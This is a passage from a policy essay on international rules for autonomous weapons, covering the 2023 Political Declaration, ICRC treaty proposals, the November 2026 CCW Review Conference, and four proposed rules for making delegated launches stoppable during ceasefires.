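The United States had already promoted a separate, non-binding set of principles, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of countries have endorsed. The first version, published in February 2023, called on states to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended behaviour. The looser November 2023 version calls for appropriate safeguards against failures and mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only as an example of how states might respond.

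Both versions, like the Pentagon's ethical principle on deactivation, cover machines that malfunction but not a drone that works correctly during a ceasefire. The December draft from Geneva was more useful here because its measure on deactivation wasn't limited to unintended behaviour. The declaration says military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command and control, but not how that chain should work when someone cuts it.

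The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes much further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the July draft as a basis for negotiations and warns against losing the detailed measures on judgement and control. It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may attack somebody who is wounded or surrendering. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

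The ICRC's reason for the second restriction also applies to drones that have lost contact. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and no one can tell a drone without a link that the army has returned the bus. A tank doesn't normally become a civilian object, so the commander's judgement at launch is much more likely to still be right an hour later.

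This would mean that commanders less often need to call off an attack to protect civilians. It wouldn't help with a ceasefire, because the ICRC's rule would still allow an attack on the tank. The ICRC is mainly concerned with protecting civilians, so governments that want to stop a war on time need something else as well.

### The November conference

By September, 76 countries supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the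 approach.

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law already applies in full and that there were no convincing reasons for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages, including for complying with the law, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The US delegation had argued in the expert group that control and human judgment help armies follow the law but aren't legal standards themselves. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, explains both positions more simply, reporting that the two countries want more freedom to develop these weapons.

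A government may sincerely believe that current law is adequate and also benefit from its vagueness. Russia was already using drones in Ukraine that a treaty along the lines the ICRC has proposed would restrict or ban.

The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a compromise. Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that the experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

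The previous review conference had already given the experts a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The 2026 mandate is somewhat stronger, because the experts now have to produce an instrument within two years. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a mandate to begin drafting, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thought a binding treaty was still possible, whereas Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

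Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. But Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out, and a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it. A weaker protocol that those three accepted might do more to make real weapons stoppable, provided that it contained something more precise than "a responsible chain of command".

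### Four rules on delegation

The experts could add such details over the next two years without reopening the argument about human control. None of the four rules below would require a human to approve each target. The rules would apply to anyone whom higher command allows to launch autonomous weapons without asking first.

Each time higher command delegated permission to launch, it would record who could launch, which weapons, where, during what period, and who could withdraw the permission. It would keep a copy of the record away from the front. Parties to the landmine protocol already have to record remotely delivered mines in a similar way.

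The other side couldn't inspect these records during a war, but it could check later that nobody had rewritten them. A headquarters could use a standard formula to turn each record into a short string of characters, then give only the string to a neutral country. The string reveals nothing useful about the record, but changing even one word would produce a different string. After a disputed attack, investigators could ask for the record and check that it matched the string. Numbering the records would expose a missing one. This method can't detect oral permission that nobody recorded.

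With a **maximum duration**, permission to launch would expire unless higher command renewed it, and each weapon would have a maximum search time. Suppose permission lasted six hours and a search two. If higher command renewed every commander's permission just before a noon ceasefire, the last launch could come just before 6 p.m. and the last strike just before 8 p.m.

The other side could verify this with its own radar and observers. An autonomous drone that struck at 9 p.m. would show that somebody had broken the rule or that a limit had failed. A strike at 7 p.m. would be ambiguous, since it might come from a unit that hadn't heard about the ceasefire or from one that was ignoring it. Shorter limits would reduce this ambiguity but make it easier for an enemy to disarm units by jamming them. Countries with nuclear submarines would demand an exemption for their nuclear weapons, because submarine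 crews may need to act after weeks without contact.

One rule would require each army to state its lost-contact default, which is what its commanders and weapons do when no order arrives. An army could demonstrate a weapon's default by jamming the weapon in front of observers. However, a crew can often change the setting between flights, so the demonstration would prove only what the weapon can do. Wreckage is better evidence of what it did. Ukrainian investigators could tell that some Russian drones had no antennas for contacting an operator, and they could read the unencrypted code on one computer. An army that expected inspections might encrypt its code, so the rule would have to require a readable record of this one setting.

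A commander's default is harder to verify because it exists only in orders and training. Exercises might reveal it, but armies don't usually let their enemies watch those.

A notice rule would require each side to tell the other, or a neutral go-between, which office can order all its units to stop and which office would take over if the first were destroyed. A treaty could make this a general duty, and each ceasefire agreement could list the specific offices.

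It would also be fairly easy to test. Before a general ceasefire, the named office could order a two-hour halt along one part of the front, and the other side could see whether the firing stopped. If Iran had named its interim council in March 2026, such a test might have shown within hours that the Guards' missile units would not obey it. The other side couldn't tell from a failed test whether the order had got lost or the units had refused it, but it would know not to rely on that office's signature.

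### The objections

The Russian argument that existing law suffices is strongest for attacks on civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already prohibits them, whether a person or a computer chooses the target. Existing law also requires commanders to take precautions and makes states responsible for officers who disobey. Ceasefire agreements may also be a better place for deadlines and lists of offices, because negotiators can fit them to the particular war.

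Ceasefire agreements could cover the notice rule and perhaps much of the record-keeping, but they come too late to change equipment. If an army's drones have no receivers or clocks on the day of the ceasefire, negotiators can't add them to the drones in the air. An army also can't easily introduce expiring permission to units it has already lost contact with. The equipment and the expiring permission both have to be in place before the war, and no existing rule clearly requires either.

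Disclosure could also help an enemy. If an army announced that its units stop attacking after six hours without contact, its opponent would know how long to jam them. If it announced that its drones return home when they lose the link, jammers would become more useful. Naming the officers who can order a halt might give the enemy a list of people to kill, a serious worry after the strikes on Iran's leaders on February 28, 2026. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

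Most of this information doesn't need to be public. An army could notify an office and a radio channel instead of a person and an address. It could deposit its lost-contact settings with a neutral country, sealed until an investigation, though this would make the rule much less useful for predicting what a drone will do. The treaty could set a single maximum duration for every unit's permission. If the maximum were six hours, an enemy would know that a unit's permission lasted no longer than that, but not whether the unit's actual limit was six hours or forty minutes.
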